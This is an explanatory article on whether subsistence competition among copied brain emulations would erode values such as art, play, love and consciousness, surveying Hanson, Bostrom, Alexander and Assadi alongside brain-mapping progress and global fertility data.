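# Would competition among uploaded minds preserve or erode human values?

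## What uploaded minds are and why their values might change

Whole brain emulation, or mind uploading, is a proposed way of running a model of a person's brain on a computer. The emulated mind, also called an "upload" or "em", would be software detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. Economists and philosophers have argued about the idea for more than thirty years, because copying software costs almost nothing and copied minds would have to compete for work and for the hardware that runs them. They disagree over whether this competition would erode the things people value for their own sake, such as consciousness, play, art, friendship and love, or whether these would last because minds that have them do better.

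### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the usual proposal for uploading a mind in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Technicians freeze a brain, slice it and scan each slice at high resolution. Software then combines the images into a three-dimensional map of the neurons, the connections between them (synapses) and the strength of each connection. A model adds rules for how each small part behaves, such as how much input makes a given kind of neuron fire. The map and rules together form a program. Running this program on a large enough computer, with something to serve as eyes, ears and hands, should reproduce what the brain would have done.

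The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, likened uploading a mind to porting a program to a new type of computer. A programmer who knows the language can port code without understanding what it does. Engineers could likewise run a brain on a computer without knowing how it thinks, if they had good models of its smallest parts.

An uploaded mind would have to be an emulation of a person's brain, not just a convincing imitation of the person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as its target, and an emulation only if it produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation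 would recall the event or report that it had no such memory. The argument about values needs emulations in this strict sense, because it assumes minds that keep a real person's motives as well as the ability to do that person's job.

### How far the work has got

To emulate a brain, researchers need recordings of living brains, maps of their wiring, and computer models that combine the two. Recording is the least advanced of the three. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as covering a whole brain if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, and no laboratory has simultaneously recorded that share of individual neurons in any species. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in the larval zebrafish and about half of the nervous system in the worm *C. elegans*.

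Mapping has moved faster. Complete wiring maps exist for the worm and the fruit fly. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced the largest so far in *A connectomics milestone*, covering the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The largest mouse map covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human map also covers about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Reconstruction cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map and costs about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At that price, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost more than $8 trillion. Maximilian Schons, who helped to write the 2025 report, expects the price to keep falling. In Asimov Press'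 *Building Brains on a Computer*, he estimates that a full map of the mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, would take about five years and $100 million, or under $1.50 a neuron.

Simulating a brain takes more than a map of its connections, as the best-known fly model shows. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, examines this model, which Philip Shiu and others in Kristin Scott's group at Berkeley published in 2024. Each model neuron accumulates current, leaks some of it away, fires at a threshold and resets. Only the wiring and the number of contacts between neurons come from the map. A separate program predicted which chemical each synapse uses, and the modellers gave every neuron the same threshold and time constant because nobody can measure these cell by cell. When they switched on the sugar-sensing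 neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. Tests on living flies confirmed some of the model's other predictions and contradicted some.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body. Its chief executive announced the result in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), claiming 91% accuracy in behaviour. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, soon rebutted the claim of an upload in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It pointed out that the body model already contained the routines for walking and grooming, and that the brain model only triggered them. It also asked whether the brain model held the memories or synaptic strengths of any individual fly, and called it generic if it did not. An emulation of a person would likewise have to hold that person's own memories or synaptic strengths.

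Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain also exist, but they don't emulate any particular person. In 2024 a team at Fudan University ran 86 billion model neurons on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of natural speed. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. *CerebroSim* (2026) reports a run with as many neurons on 18,432 supercomputer nodes, also with wiring derived from diffusion imaging. That simulation had no synaptic plasticity, the change in connections through which brains learn, so a worker built that way could not be trained.

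Researchers forecast simulations of small animals' brains confidently, but their forecasts for human brains are vague. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, estimates that simulations of zebrafish and fly brains are three to eight years away. It puts a human brain simulation "a few decades" away and says it would need roughly a whole data centre. Computing power may not be the main constraint, as researchers cited in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* stress the limits on how much of a living brain anyone can measure. All these estimates come from people who work on the problem, and they suggest that human brain emulation is a serious research aim with no reliable date.

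### What copying does to wages

Once a mind is a file, anyone with the file and spare hardware can make another worker. The new copy starts with the same memories, skills and habits as the original and diverges from there, so nobody has to raise or train it. Bostrom notes that a human newborn takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity, and suggests that a population of uploads could double in days or less.

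The same program could also run at different speeds. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that hardware costs would be roughly proportional to speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human would experience a thousand years in one calendar year.

Owners could pause a mind, store it or delete it. Hanson thinks uploaded minds, or ems, could afford to save an archive copy every five minutes of their own time. He expects short-lived copies, which he calls spurs, to do most of the work. An em would split off a spur at the start of the working day, and the spur would end or retire by the time the day was over.

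Cheap copying pushes wages down towards the cost of hardware. Suppose the hardware and energy for one lawyer's mind cost $10 a day, and contract lawyers earn $200. Running one more copy of a willing lawyer then yields a profit of up to $190 a day. Each extra copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the fee, so copying stays profitable until the wage falls to about $10, plus whatever margin the least demanding lawyer insists on. The $10 is subsistence income, which just covers the cost of staying in existence.

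The argument holds even if most people reject such terms. Hanson points out that a few willing lawyers would be enough, as long as there were too many of them to collude, and that copies of a single person might then make up a large share of all contract lawyers. He later estimated that almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once firms had scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. Such poverty need not involve hunger, pain or sickness, and total wealth would rise even as wages fell.

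Several things could weaken the result. Governments could restrict copying if they coordinated worldwide, though Hanson thinks this would take strong surveillance. In creative trades, a thousand copies of one mind may be worth less than a thousand different people. Hanson also assumes that emulation arrives while other software still falls well short of human ability, so that human-like labour stays in demand. The 67 specialists surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) expected the first computers with subjective experience to be machine-learning systems rather than brain simulations. If machine-learning systems also match human workers first, emulated minds would face cheaper rivals as well as one another, and might have little work left to compete for.

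### Three conditions for selection

Low wages would change how emulated minds live, but changing what the minds are like would also require a shift in the make-up of the population because some types are copied or survive more than others. Biologists call this selection, and it happens wherever individuals vary, pass on their traits, and leave unequal numbers of successors.

The initial variation among uploaded minds would come from the people scanned, who would differ in how much leisure they want, how little pay they would accept, and how they feel about having thousands of copies or about one of those copies ending. All the copies descended from one person, called a copy clan, start out the same and diverge only through separate experience, ageing and deliberate adjustment. Selection would therefore act mainly between clans at first.

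Copies of an uploaded mind would resemble their original far more closely than children resemble their parents. A child gets half its genes from each parent and picks up many of its values from friends, teachers and the wider culture, while a copy would inherit everything from one original, including a conviction formed the day before. Hanson infers that ideas spreading from mind to mind would be less able to interfere with selection than they are among biological people. How exact the inheritance would stay over many rounds of copying is a separate question.

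Some minds would be copied more than others because money would buy copies directly. A clan that earns more than it costs can pay for more hardware, and lenders would back the minds most likely to repay. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. He does not expect the poorest or the most prolific clans to win. Minds reluctant to copy themselves would lose share of wealth and population, while minds that copy themselves for company would multiply for a while and then fall behind. The advantage would go to minds whose choices about both work and rest bring their clan the highest long-run return.

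Biologists measure this advantage as fitness, the rate at which a type increases relative to its rivals. Small differences compound, so a clan that gains 1% on a rival in each round of copying doubles in relative size after about seventy rounds. In biological populations, a round takes a generation. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious community that averaged nine children per family for a century, as the kind of minority that could eventually dominate, but technology and custom now change much faster than birth rates can reshape a species. Emulated minds would remove that delay because they could be copied without waiting a generation.

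Nothing so far settles whether the population would keep or lose traits such as a love of art or friendship. Selection would preserve or remove each trait depending on how much it helps or hurts the copying success of the minds that have it.

### The values at issue

Bostrom lists activities that people enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, love, art, games, conversation, friendship and parenting. Consciousness is a separate case, because on his account a society without it would contain no one whose welfare mattered, however advanced its technology. People disagree about whether an emulated mind would be conscious at all. Hanson observed in 1994 that it would have to act as if it felt things, because the original brain did. The specialists in Caviola and Saad's survey judged brain simulations the type of computer system most likely to be capable of experience, but the survey probably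 overrepresented people who already took digital minds seriously.

The worry that competition would erode some human values raises three separate questions: whether those values would survive, how fast they would disappear, and whether losing them would be bad. Hanson predicts, for example, that few emulated minds would raise children, because an adult copy can work at once and a child seldom repays its cost. This is a claim about survival, which can be tested partly with evidence about costs and returns. The speed of the change depends on other facts, such as how much people vary in their wish for children and how often minds are copied. Hanson thought the wish for children might be the hardest value to change. Whether losing it would be bad is a moral question that can't be settled by counting which clans survive.

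Hanson expects selection to favour minds that regard the end of a short-lived copy as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much. People who accept this forecast can still disagree about whether the change in attitude would be a deep loss or a sensible adjustment to new facts.

### The debate since 1994

In a 1994 article in the magazine *Extropy*, Hanson made the wage argument and predicted that evolution would again shape human values. The article's tone was cheerful, and he advised politicians to tax uploads at most, not ban them, because their arrival could leave nearly everyone richer.

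Ten years later Bostrom drew on the same economics and reached a darker conclusion. He attacked what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep producing richer forms of life because it has done so until now. Against it he sketched two possible futures, one without consciousness and one with nothing but work, without claiming that either would happen. He argued that if competition did lead to such a future, only a world order with a single decision-maker at the top could prevent it.

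In 2009 Hanson called the present era the "dreamtime", a temporary period in which wealth lets people act on values that don't help them reproduce. *The Age of Em* (2016) developed the idea into a book-length forecast. Its emulated minds are poor again and work perhaps twelve hours a day, yet they tend to be married and religious, and they spend their free time in beautiful virtual places.

Bostrom's paper already raised one reply, that dancing, joking and throwing parties may persist because they are hard-to-fake signals of ability or wealth. He took this possibility seriously but doubted it. Other critics hold that friendship and rest make workers more productive, so competition would reward them. Another reply is that a patient mind, one that gives distant outcomes a lot of weight, could save and copy itself as much as any rival now and spend the proceeds later on what it cares about.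 Some also hold that descendants are entitled to their own values. Hanson leans toward this view, and remarks that ems would seem no stranger to us than we would to our ancestors.

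## The argument that competition would strip away what people value

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom gave two reasons to distrust the Panglossian view that evolution will keep improving life. One is that the record of past progress may be a biased sample. Suppose life dies out early on 99.9% of the planets where it appears. Everyone able to study their planet's history would then live on one of the remaining 0.1%, and would see an unbroken rise from replicators to thinking beings. They would see the same rise if life nearly always flourished, so we can't tell from the record alone which is true.

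Bostrom's main reason applies even if the rise was close to inevitable. Competition spreads whatever copies itself best under the conditions of the time. The desires behind humour, love and games helped our ancestors reproduce, but nothing guarantees that they would help an uploaded mind multiply. He saw no strong reason to accept or reject the assumption that future conditions would favour minds without these desires, and concluded that agnosticism fits the evidence better than confidence.

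### Hiring out the mind

In Bostrom's first scenario, "The Mindless Outsourcers", some people upload themselves and make many copies. Neuroscientists gradually learn to isolate parts of an emulated brain, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other people's brains. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which pushes modules towards standard forms. Uploads then start buying services that their own minds used to perform. They rent an arithmetic module to do their accounts and a language module to express their thoughts. Eventually they hire an executive module to study their goals and run their lives accordingly. Uploads can still do all this unaided, as people can still knit their own cardigans, but those who do are less efficient and lose out to those who outsource.

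Each purchase makes sense to the buyer, but the series may end with only specialised modules trading with one another and no whole mind among them. Such a society could be cleverer than anything that exists now and still contain no conscious being. Bostrom thought a mind on silicon matters as much as one made of neurons, so he did not object to machines replacing biological people. He worried that the replacements would be things people value only for their use, like a company that people close when it no longer serves anyone, or a diseased piece of brain that a surgeon can remove without harming anybody if the rest works better afterwards.

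The scenario assumes that splitting minds into modules would be profitable, but Bostrom granted that it might not be. A mathematics module may have to fit its particular language module, and both may have to fit the executive one, so the most efficient unit could be about the size of a human mind. He answered that human-type minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which can't swap parts or send each other signals at high bandwidth. This answer keeps the scenario possible but doesn't show that it is probable. He also mentioned, without reviewing it, the economic literature on why firms exist. Firms keep much of their work in-house because arranging every task by contract is expensive, and similar costs might keep a mind in one piece.

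### Work without play

In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds stay whole and conscious, but activities people enjoy for their own sake become rare or vanish. Bostrom suggested that the fittest way of life might be non-stop, repetitive drudgery, aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". This scenario requires less new technology than outsourcing does, because it needs only that clans differ in how much they play and that play uses more resources than it returns.

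In a made-up example, one clan works sixteen hours a day, while another works twelve and spends four on music. If both produce the same amount per hour, the first clan earns a third more from the same hardware and can pay for more copies. If the music makes the second clan more than a third more productive per hour, that clan earns more. Bostrom's scenario describes the case in which play costs more than it returns, and he offered no measurements to show that this case is the likely one.

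### Art and jokes as signals

The reply that dancing and joking may persist as hard-to-fake signals draws on biology. People did both long before they were rich, and other animals put on extravagant displays. Only a fit peacock can maintain a huge tail, so a peahen that prefers huge tails ends up with a fit mate. If a poem is likewise good evidence of the poet's intelligence, competition could preserve art even if art had no other use.

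Bostrom gave three reasons for doubt. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying. Minds might also find more efficient ways to prove their quality. Professional lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits and Rolex watches, and in future an auditor might inspect a mind directly and certify what it can do. The certificate would be as hard to fake as a symphony, but an honest mind would need far fewer resources to obtain it. Finally, some displays use up resources without having any value in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs of the American Northwest competed by destroying accumulated wealth at potlatch ceremonies. Signalling could survive among uploads in forms like that, or like macho posturing, while music disappeared.

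Direct auditing is the most damaging of these points, because it would remove the need for display between any two minds that could check each other. It is also the most speculative, since nobody can yet read a person's loyalty or talent from a brain scan. Copying would remove only one motive for display. People also compete for allies and prestige, and Bostrom quoted an author who counted road systems and Moon landings among the results of such competition.

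### Extinction and a shrinking share

Bostrom called minds that keep consciousness and an interest in things for their own sake "eudaemonic agents". Rivals might outcompete them in two senses. The eudaemonic agents might lose their resources and die out, as usually happens when one organism displaces another, or they might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth kept falling.

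The outcome depends largely on whether total resources grow. Suppose that eudaemonic minds start with 900 units of hardware and hard-working minds with 100. The eudaemonic group spends some of its income on play and grows by 1% in each round of copying, while the hard-working group grows by 2%. If hardware is instead fixed at 1,000 units, the hard-working group gains the same relative advantage each round, but only by taking units from the eudaemonic group.

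| Rounds of copying | Eudaemonic share | Their hardware if the supply grows | Their hardware if the supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 900 | 900 |
| 223 | 50% | about 8,300 | 500 |
| 700 | 0.9% | about 953,000 | 9 |
| 925 | 0.1% | about 8.9 million | just under 1 |

The shares are the same in both cases, but the eudaemonic group is richer than ever if the supply grows and has practically ceased to exist if the supply is fixed.

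Bostrom doubted that a dwindling minority could hold on to its property for ever against more powerful neighbours. Even if it could, he called a shrinking share a disaster, because the fast growers would use up matter, space and sunlight that eudaemonic minds could have put to better use. His judgement depends on comparing the outcome with what might have been. Someone who asks only whether good lives continue, or how many there are, could count the outcome in the growing-supply column as a success. Bostrom allowed that rivals without eudaemonic traits could be beneficial on balance if they added enough to total resources.

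### The general form of the trap

*Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, describes a wider class of such problems, which he calls multipolar traps. In these traps, people compete for one thing, and each can gain an edge by sacrificing something else they value. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, their relative positions are the same as before, and all of them are worse off.

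In his fish-farm example, a thousand farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so if all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone runs one, each farm earns $700. But a farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste, so he gains $299 whatever the others do. Once 400 farmers have switched off their filters, each of them earns $600, less than when everyone filtered, and those who still filter earn $300.

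Another of Alexander's examples is closer to the case of uploaded minds. Intelligent rats land on an island full of food and spend their days eating and making art. They multiply until food runs short, and then rats that compete for food instead of making art displace the others. Births and deaths are enough to make art disappear, even if no rat changes its mind, and copying would be enough among uploads.

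Alexander also asked why the world isn't already like the island. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Moloch Hasn't Won* summarizes his answer as four restraints: spare resources, physical limits, competition to supply things people like, and coordination. Technology can weaken these restraints. Easy copying would soon use up spare resources, and emulated workers would escape many limits of the body. Better technology might help or hinder coordination.

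Zvi thinks the fear goes too far. He argues that people who expect the worst treat the world as perfectly competitive, at least over time, so that any sacrifice that could give someone an advantage becomes one that everyone must make. Real kingdoms don't reliably expand until they break. This is a fair criticism of Alexander's picture of the present, but it has less force against a future of uploads, because an unlimited supply of identical workers is close to what economists mean by perfect competition. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander’s Moloch*, a reply on an economics and science blog, objects instead that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish behaviour, and that the outlook improves if people are only 95% selfish. That could solve the problem in the lake example, where decent farmers might keep a pact. It helps less where some types multiply faster than others, because a kind majority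 can't stop a ruthless minority from copying itself without making and enforcing rules.

Earlier that month, Alexander had applied the argument to digital minds like Hanson's ems in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), a post preserved by Slate Star Codex Abridged. He was "pretty sure" that subsistence competition, combined with the power to edit minds, would necessarily remove whatever was not directly and maximally productive, including love, family, art and hobbies. Editing matters because a clan could delete its own taste for music without waiting for an unmusical rival to replace it. Alexander's claim that this would necessarily happen is much stronger than Bostrom's, and he gives little argument for it. He warned readers that the second half of the post was "total crackpottery", and he thought a world under a single controlling power was more likely.

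### Futures that almost nobody would choose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls this outcome an evolutionary future, in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. To meet his definition, the outcome must be persistently and significantly different from what the dominant actors would have chosen before the competition began. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied doesn't count, and neither does competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections.

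Assadi's historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than foragers did, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. Most people would probably have rejected this change if they had been given the choice.

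He describes two mechanisms that could make such an outcome last. One is that competition might settle into a stable equilibrium. Technology now changes so fast that the practices best suited to one period seldom have time to displace all others before conditions change. If technical progress stopped, the practices that were then most competitive could spread everywhere and persist indefinitely.

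Competition might also change what the actors want. Even if people or their successors could later stop competing and choose freely, they would choose according to the altered values. Assadi suggests that digital minds might evolve to focus better, be more committed to work, enjoy it more, or be more afraid of underperforming. Selection for output alone could favor either enjoyment or fear, though the resulting lives would be very different. Traits that no longer helped might disappear, as feet did in whales.

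Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, coined the term "value erosion" for the possibility that competition would permanently and drastically reduce what the future could be worth. Assadi thinks this danger is plausible because fitness and goodness are different properties. Evolution has already produced many good things, so an evolutionary future need not be bad, but it would be strange to assume without argument that fitness and goodness always go together.

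### What the argument depends on

All these versions assume that the valued trait reduces output. Bostrom built this assumption into his scenarios and didn't try to prove it. Alexander moved too quickly from "not directly productive" to "doomed", because something can be useful indirectly. Workers produce nothing while they sleep, for example, but a worker who never sleeps soon produces less than one who does. The size of the reduction also matters. Other things being equal, a trait that slows a clan's growth by 0.1% in each round takes about ten times as long to become rare as one that slows it by 1%.

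The argument also requires rivals that lack the trait. Bostrom thought uploads could prevent random copying errors by checking each copy against the original before running it. New types of mind could still arise when someone combined modules or enhanced an ability, or when a mind learned and matured. He also argued that the starting population would surely include some people who would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure. This is convincing for leisure, since people already differ greatly in how much they want, but not for consciousness, since everyone scanned would have been conscious. Unconscious rivals would have to come from later redesign, such as the outsourcing in Bostrom's first scenario.

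The remaining premise is that nothing limits copying. Bostrom pointed out that a population of uploads could grow exponentially, while even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light would gain resources only polynomially, so the population would eventually outgrow its resources. A government that guaranteed every upload an income and allowed unlimited copying would soon go bankrupt. With limits on copying, minds could stay above subsistence and keep some unprofitable habits. A clan that already owned enough hardware could keep such habits even if its rivals copied without limit, provided its property was safe. Its share would shrink, but it would not have to die out.

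### Bostrom's case for a single authority

If the premises hold, Bostrom argued, no single community could protect eudaemonic minds for long. Suppose a country taxed drudgery to subsidise play. Neighbours without the policy would produce more and outgrow it, so selection among countries would replace selection among minds. A country that foresaw this might abandon its policy before losing any ground. Bostrom therefore thought that only a world order with a single decision-maker, which he called a "singleton", could steer the outcome. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a dominant machine, a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code that secured its own enforcement. Without outside competitors, it could maintain policies that lowered output. He thought free markets would not protect eudaemonic minds, partly because their survival is a public good that individuals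 would underpay for.

He considered one way such minds might survive without a plan. In a general war over resources, some of them might join the winning coalition, and if its members could bind themselves permanently, the survivors would be safe. But that coalition would itself be a singleton, and war would be a destructive and dangerous way to create one.

Assadi disputes the "only", since he thinks that strong coordination among independent states or a lasting advantage of defence over attack could also hold competition back. The most isolated foragers, perhaps including the Andaman Islanders, kept their way of life for as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them. Assadi uses the three conditions to set a minimum for the risk. If each condition has an even chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5%, leaving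 aside extinction and a takeover by AI. Dismissing the possibility would require being very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold.

Bostrom was cautious about acting on his conclusion. He warned that a singleton might become a permanent, worldwide tyranny, and he left open what policies people should promote now.

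## The claim that today's values are a product of temporary wealth

In *This is the Dream Time*, a 2009 essay on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that leisure, art and charity are common today because people are temporarily rich enough to afford them. This would explain why they aren't already scarce if competition removes traits that don't help their bearers multiply. In Aboriginal Australian belief, the events of the dreamtime established society's values and laws. Hanson expects distant descendants to see the present similarly, as a short, legendary age when people acted on "crazy non-adaptive things" and shaped everything that followed.

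### Why high incomes might end

Income per person rises only while output grows faster than population. Hanson says this faster growth is recent and argues that it can't go on. Even if income doubled only once a century, after a million years it would be about 10³⁰⁰⁰ times higher, while the galaxy contains only about 10⁷⁰ atoms.

Growth would reach its limit long before the million years were up. Income that doubles every century reaches 10⁷⁰ times its starting level in about 23,000 years, and grows by a further factor of a billion billion in only 6,000 more. For growth to last the full million years, a single atom would have to yield about 10²⁹³⁰ times as much as today's whole economy. Steady growth must therefore eventually end if there is any limit to the value people can get from a given amount of matter.

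Neither output nor population can double forever, and if population stopped growing first, each person could stay rich indefinitely. Hanson's prediction that people will be poor therefore needs a further premise, that some groups will keep multiplying for as long as they can afford to. He pointed to Hutterites, Hmong and Mormons as minorities that were growing much faster than the rich societies around them. He argued that such groups would eventually outgrow the economy and bring incomes down to near subsistence unless strong central controls prevented it. He thought people would still be "basically happy."

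Copying could make the population of uploaded minds outgrow the economy within years, so the size of the galaxy hardly matters in their case. The premise about fast-growing groups is much more important. It amounts to a claim that those who want to multiply will eventually dominate those who would rather spend their income on other things. Human birth rates are the closest thing to a real-world test of this claim.

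### Why this era might be unusual

Hanson calls the present unusual mainly because wealth protects people from their mistakes. People with savings can act on false beliefs for decades and still live long and happily, while their ancestors had less room for error. He adds that because knowledge now grows so quickly that almost any claim seems possible, nobody can confidently dismiss a belief as a delusion.

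Hanson's other reasons concern habits that evolved in a poorer world. Few physical goods lasted long enough to help our ancestors through the next famine, but allies and a good reputation did. He thinks people therefore evolved to put more effort into leisure, medicine, charity, morals and patriotism when times are good, as they have been throughout the modern era by ancestral standards. Our ancestors also heard music and stories only occasionally, in safe places such as the campfire, where getting carried away did little harm. Specialists now supply both all day, and professional writers persuade better than anyone in a small tribe could. He believes abstract thinking evolved largely to make a good impression, but it now guides decisions about a much larger world.

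He cites the demographic transition, in which people had fewer children as they grew richer, as evidence that behaviour no longer closely serves reproduction. He also cites spending on medicine that doesn't improve health at the margin and on education that doesn't make people more productive.

The essay contains no measurements to support these reasons, and some would be hard to test. The reasons also concern how much art and leisure people have more than whether they have any. Hanson describes our ancestors' behaviour as usually adaptive, and those ancestors sang and told stories. If he is right, the end of the dreamtime would threaten constant access to music more than occasional singing and storytelling.

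### Hanson's revision

Hanson returned to the essay in 2024 in another post on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that the subject of delusions had distracted him. He had noticed that there were fewer distinct cultures and weaker selection among them, but he had missed that cultures were also changing faster from within. He had also given little thought to how hard and painful a return of selection might be.

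Hanson calls the new problem cultural drift. In *Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show podcast, he explained that some cultural change comes from responses that past selection built in, such as behaving differently when crowded or rich, and some happens because one culture outcompetes another. He counts all other change as drift, and sees no reason to expect drift to be adaptive.

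*Our Big Oops*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, argues that culture stays adaptive only if variety and selection are strong enough to keep up with drift and changes in the environment. Three hundred years ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures that were reluctant to change and suffered for their errors through famine, disease and war. Elsewhere on the blog, he describes how these merged into a few hundred national cultures and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Cultures now rarely die. The main selection pressure left is that some groups have more children than others, which he thinks takes centuries to have an effect.

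Hanson's evidence for cultural drift comes mostly from companies. He says that industries improve mainly because good firms replace bad ones, and that a firm's culture tends to decay even though its managers can dismiss people and could make a fortune by fixing it. He grants that firms and civilisations differ, so this is an analogy and doesn't measure how far national cultures have drifted. A commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that low fertility was the only harmful trend he had identified. The reply was that drift generally causes many kinds of maladaptation, which restates the theory without adding a second example, so the case rests heavily on fertility.

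The revision also changes what uploaded minds would start with. On the 2009 account, the people scanned would bring old instincts that wealth had left unchecked. On the 2024 account, they would also bring whatever values had emerged through drift by the date of the scan. Hanson has since said he is a bit more optimistic about solving the problem if ems or broadly human-level AI arrive before the present civilisation falls.

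### Falling birth rates

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived her whole life under one year's birth rates. The world rate has fallen from about 5 in 1950 to a little above 2, according to *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026). Two-thirds of people live in countries where it is below 2. United Nations figures for 2025, in Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the “replacement level”?*, range from 5.9 in Somalia and Chad to 0.8 in South Korea. The rate is 1.5 or 1.6 in the United States, Britain and France, and 1 in China.

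The world may already have too few births to replace its population. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports that two economists, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, put world fertility in 2026 at no more than 2.19 births per woman, below the 2.20 needed to keep the population stable. The United Nations figure is 2.23. The economists accept that the difference is within the margin of error. Many births also go unrecorded. *Human Extinction* (2025) cites an estimate that civil registration across 194 countries captured only 77% of births. If current trends continue, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the population to peak at about nine billion around 2056, nearly three decades earlier than the United Nations projects.

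These figures fit Hanson's claim that people now have fewer children than they could afford better than they fit his link between low fertility and great wealth. Fertility has fallen to 0.87 in Thailand and 1.01 in Colombia, which are far above subsistence but much poorer than the United States.

Recoveries from low fertility have mostly been temporary. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) counts 55 countries and territories whose fertility rate had dropped below 1.5 births per woman by 2006. In 40 of them the rate later rose by at least 0.2, but in 32 of those it has since fallen back below 1.5. Much of the rise came from women no longer postponing births as fast as before. Geruso and Spears avoid this distortion by counting the children women have over their lifetimes, and find no population where this number fell low and then rebounded.

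### Groups that still have large families

Low average fertility wouldn't refute Hanson if a growing minority kept having large families, but his own examples have done worse than he expected. Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies* reports 58,392 Hutterites in 544 North American colonies in 2024. Hutterite women had more than ten births each until the mid-twentieth century, but this fell to 4.8 by 1990 as people married later, wanted fewer children and left more often. The number of colonies grew by 12.6% between 2009 and 2024. At that rate it would take almost 90 years to double, while by Hanson's own figure the world economy doubles in less than twenty.

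Mormon families are shrinking too. *The Decline in Latter-day Saint Fertility Over the Past Decade* (2023), a post on the Latter-day Saint blog Times and Seasons, used census survey data for places such as Utah County and found a fertility decline comparable to the whole country's.

The Amish, a related Christian group that limits its use of modern technology, fit his argument much better. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 live in North America, up 32% since 2017. Families average five or more children, and at least 85% of those children join the church as adults. *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) compared national survey data with the community's own directories and found just over six children per woman in both, about as many as women born in the 1950s had. It found modest signs of birth control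 in the less strict groups and none among the most traditional. If the present growth rate continued, the Amish would number eight billion in about 300 years.

Even the Amish population is growing no faster than the world economy, so population growth at that rate would lower incomes only after economic growth slowed. There are other exceptions to the steep fall in births, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick single out Israel's Jewish population as one.

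### Whether inherited fertility reverses the decline

People from large families tend to have more children. In a Danish sample, the 8.8% of people who had four or more siblings produced 15.1% of their generation's births. If people inherit part of this tendency, each generation should contain more people who want many children, and average fertility should eventually rise. Collins and Page (2018) built a population forecast on this idea in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*.

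They began with the United Nations model, in which fertility settles around a long-term average once a country has completed its transition to small families. They replaced that average with an equation that animal breeders use:

change in fertility per five years = (h² ÷ g) × (θ − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, and θ is the average size of the family that a child comes from. The heritability h² is the share of the variation in family size that genetic differences explain. Collins and Page set it at 0.3, the middle of the range found in studies of twins and relatives. g, the number of five-year steps in a generation, is 6.

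θ is always larger than f, because childless women have nobody to pass their tendencies to and large families contribute many children. Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for random counts, which makes the gap exactly one child. With an average of 1.6 children per woman, the average child comes from a family of 2.6. Fertility then rises by 0.3 ÷ 6 = 0.05 every five years, or one extra child per woman in a century, whatever the starting level.

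This equation raised projected world fertility for 2095–2100 from 1.82 in the original model to 2.21, and projected world population in 2100 from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion. Collins and Page warned that cultural change could speed up or delay the effect. World fertility has since fallen much faster than they projected and is already close to their figure of 2.21 for 2095–2100.

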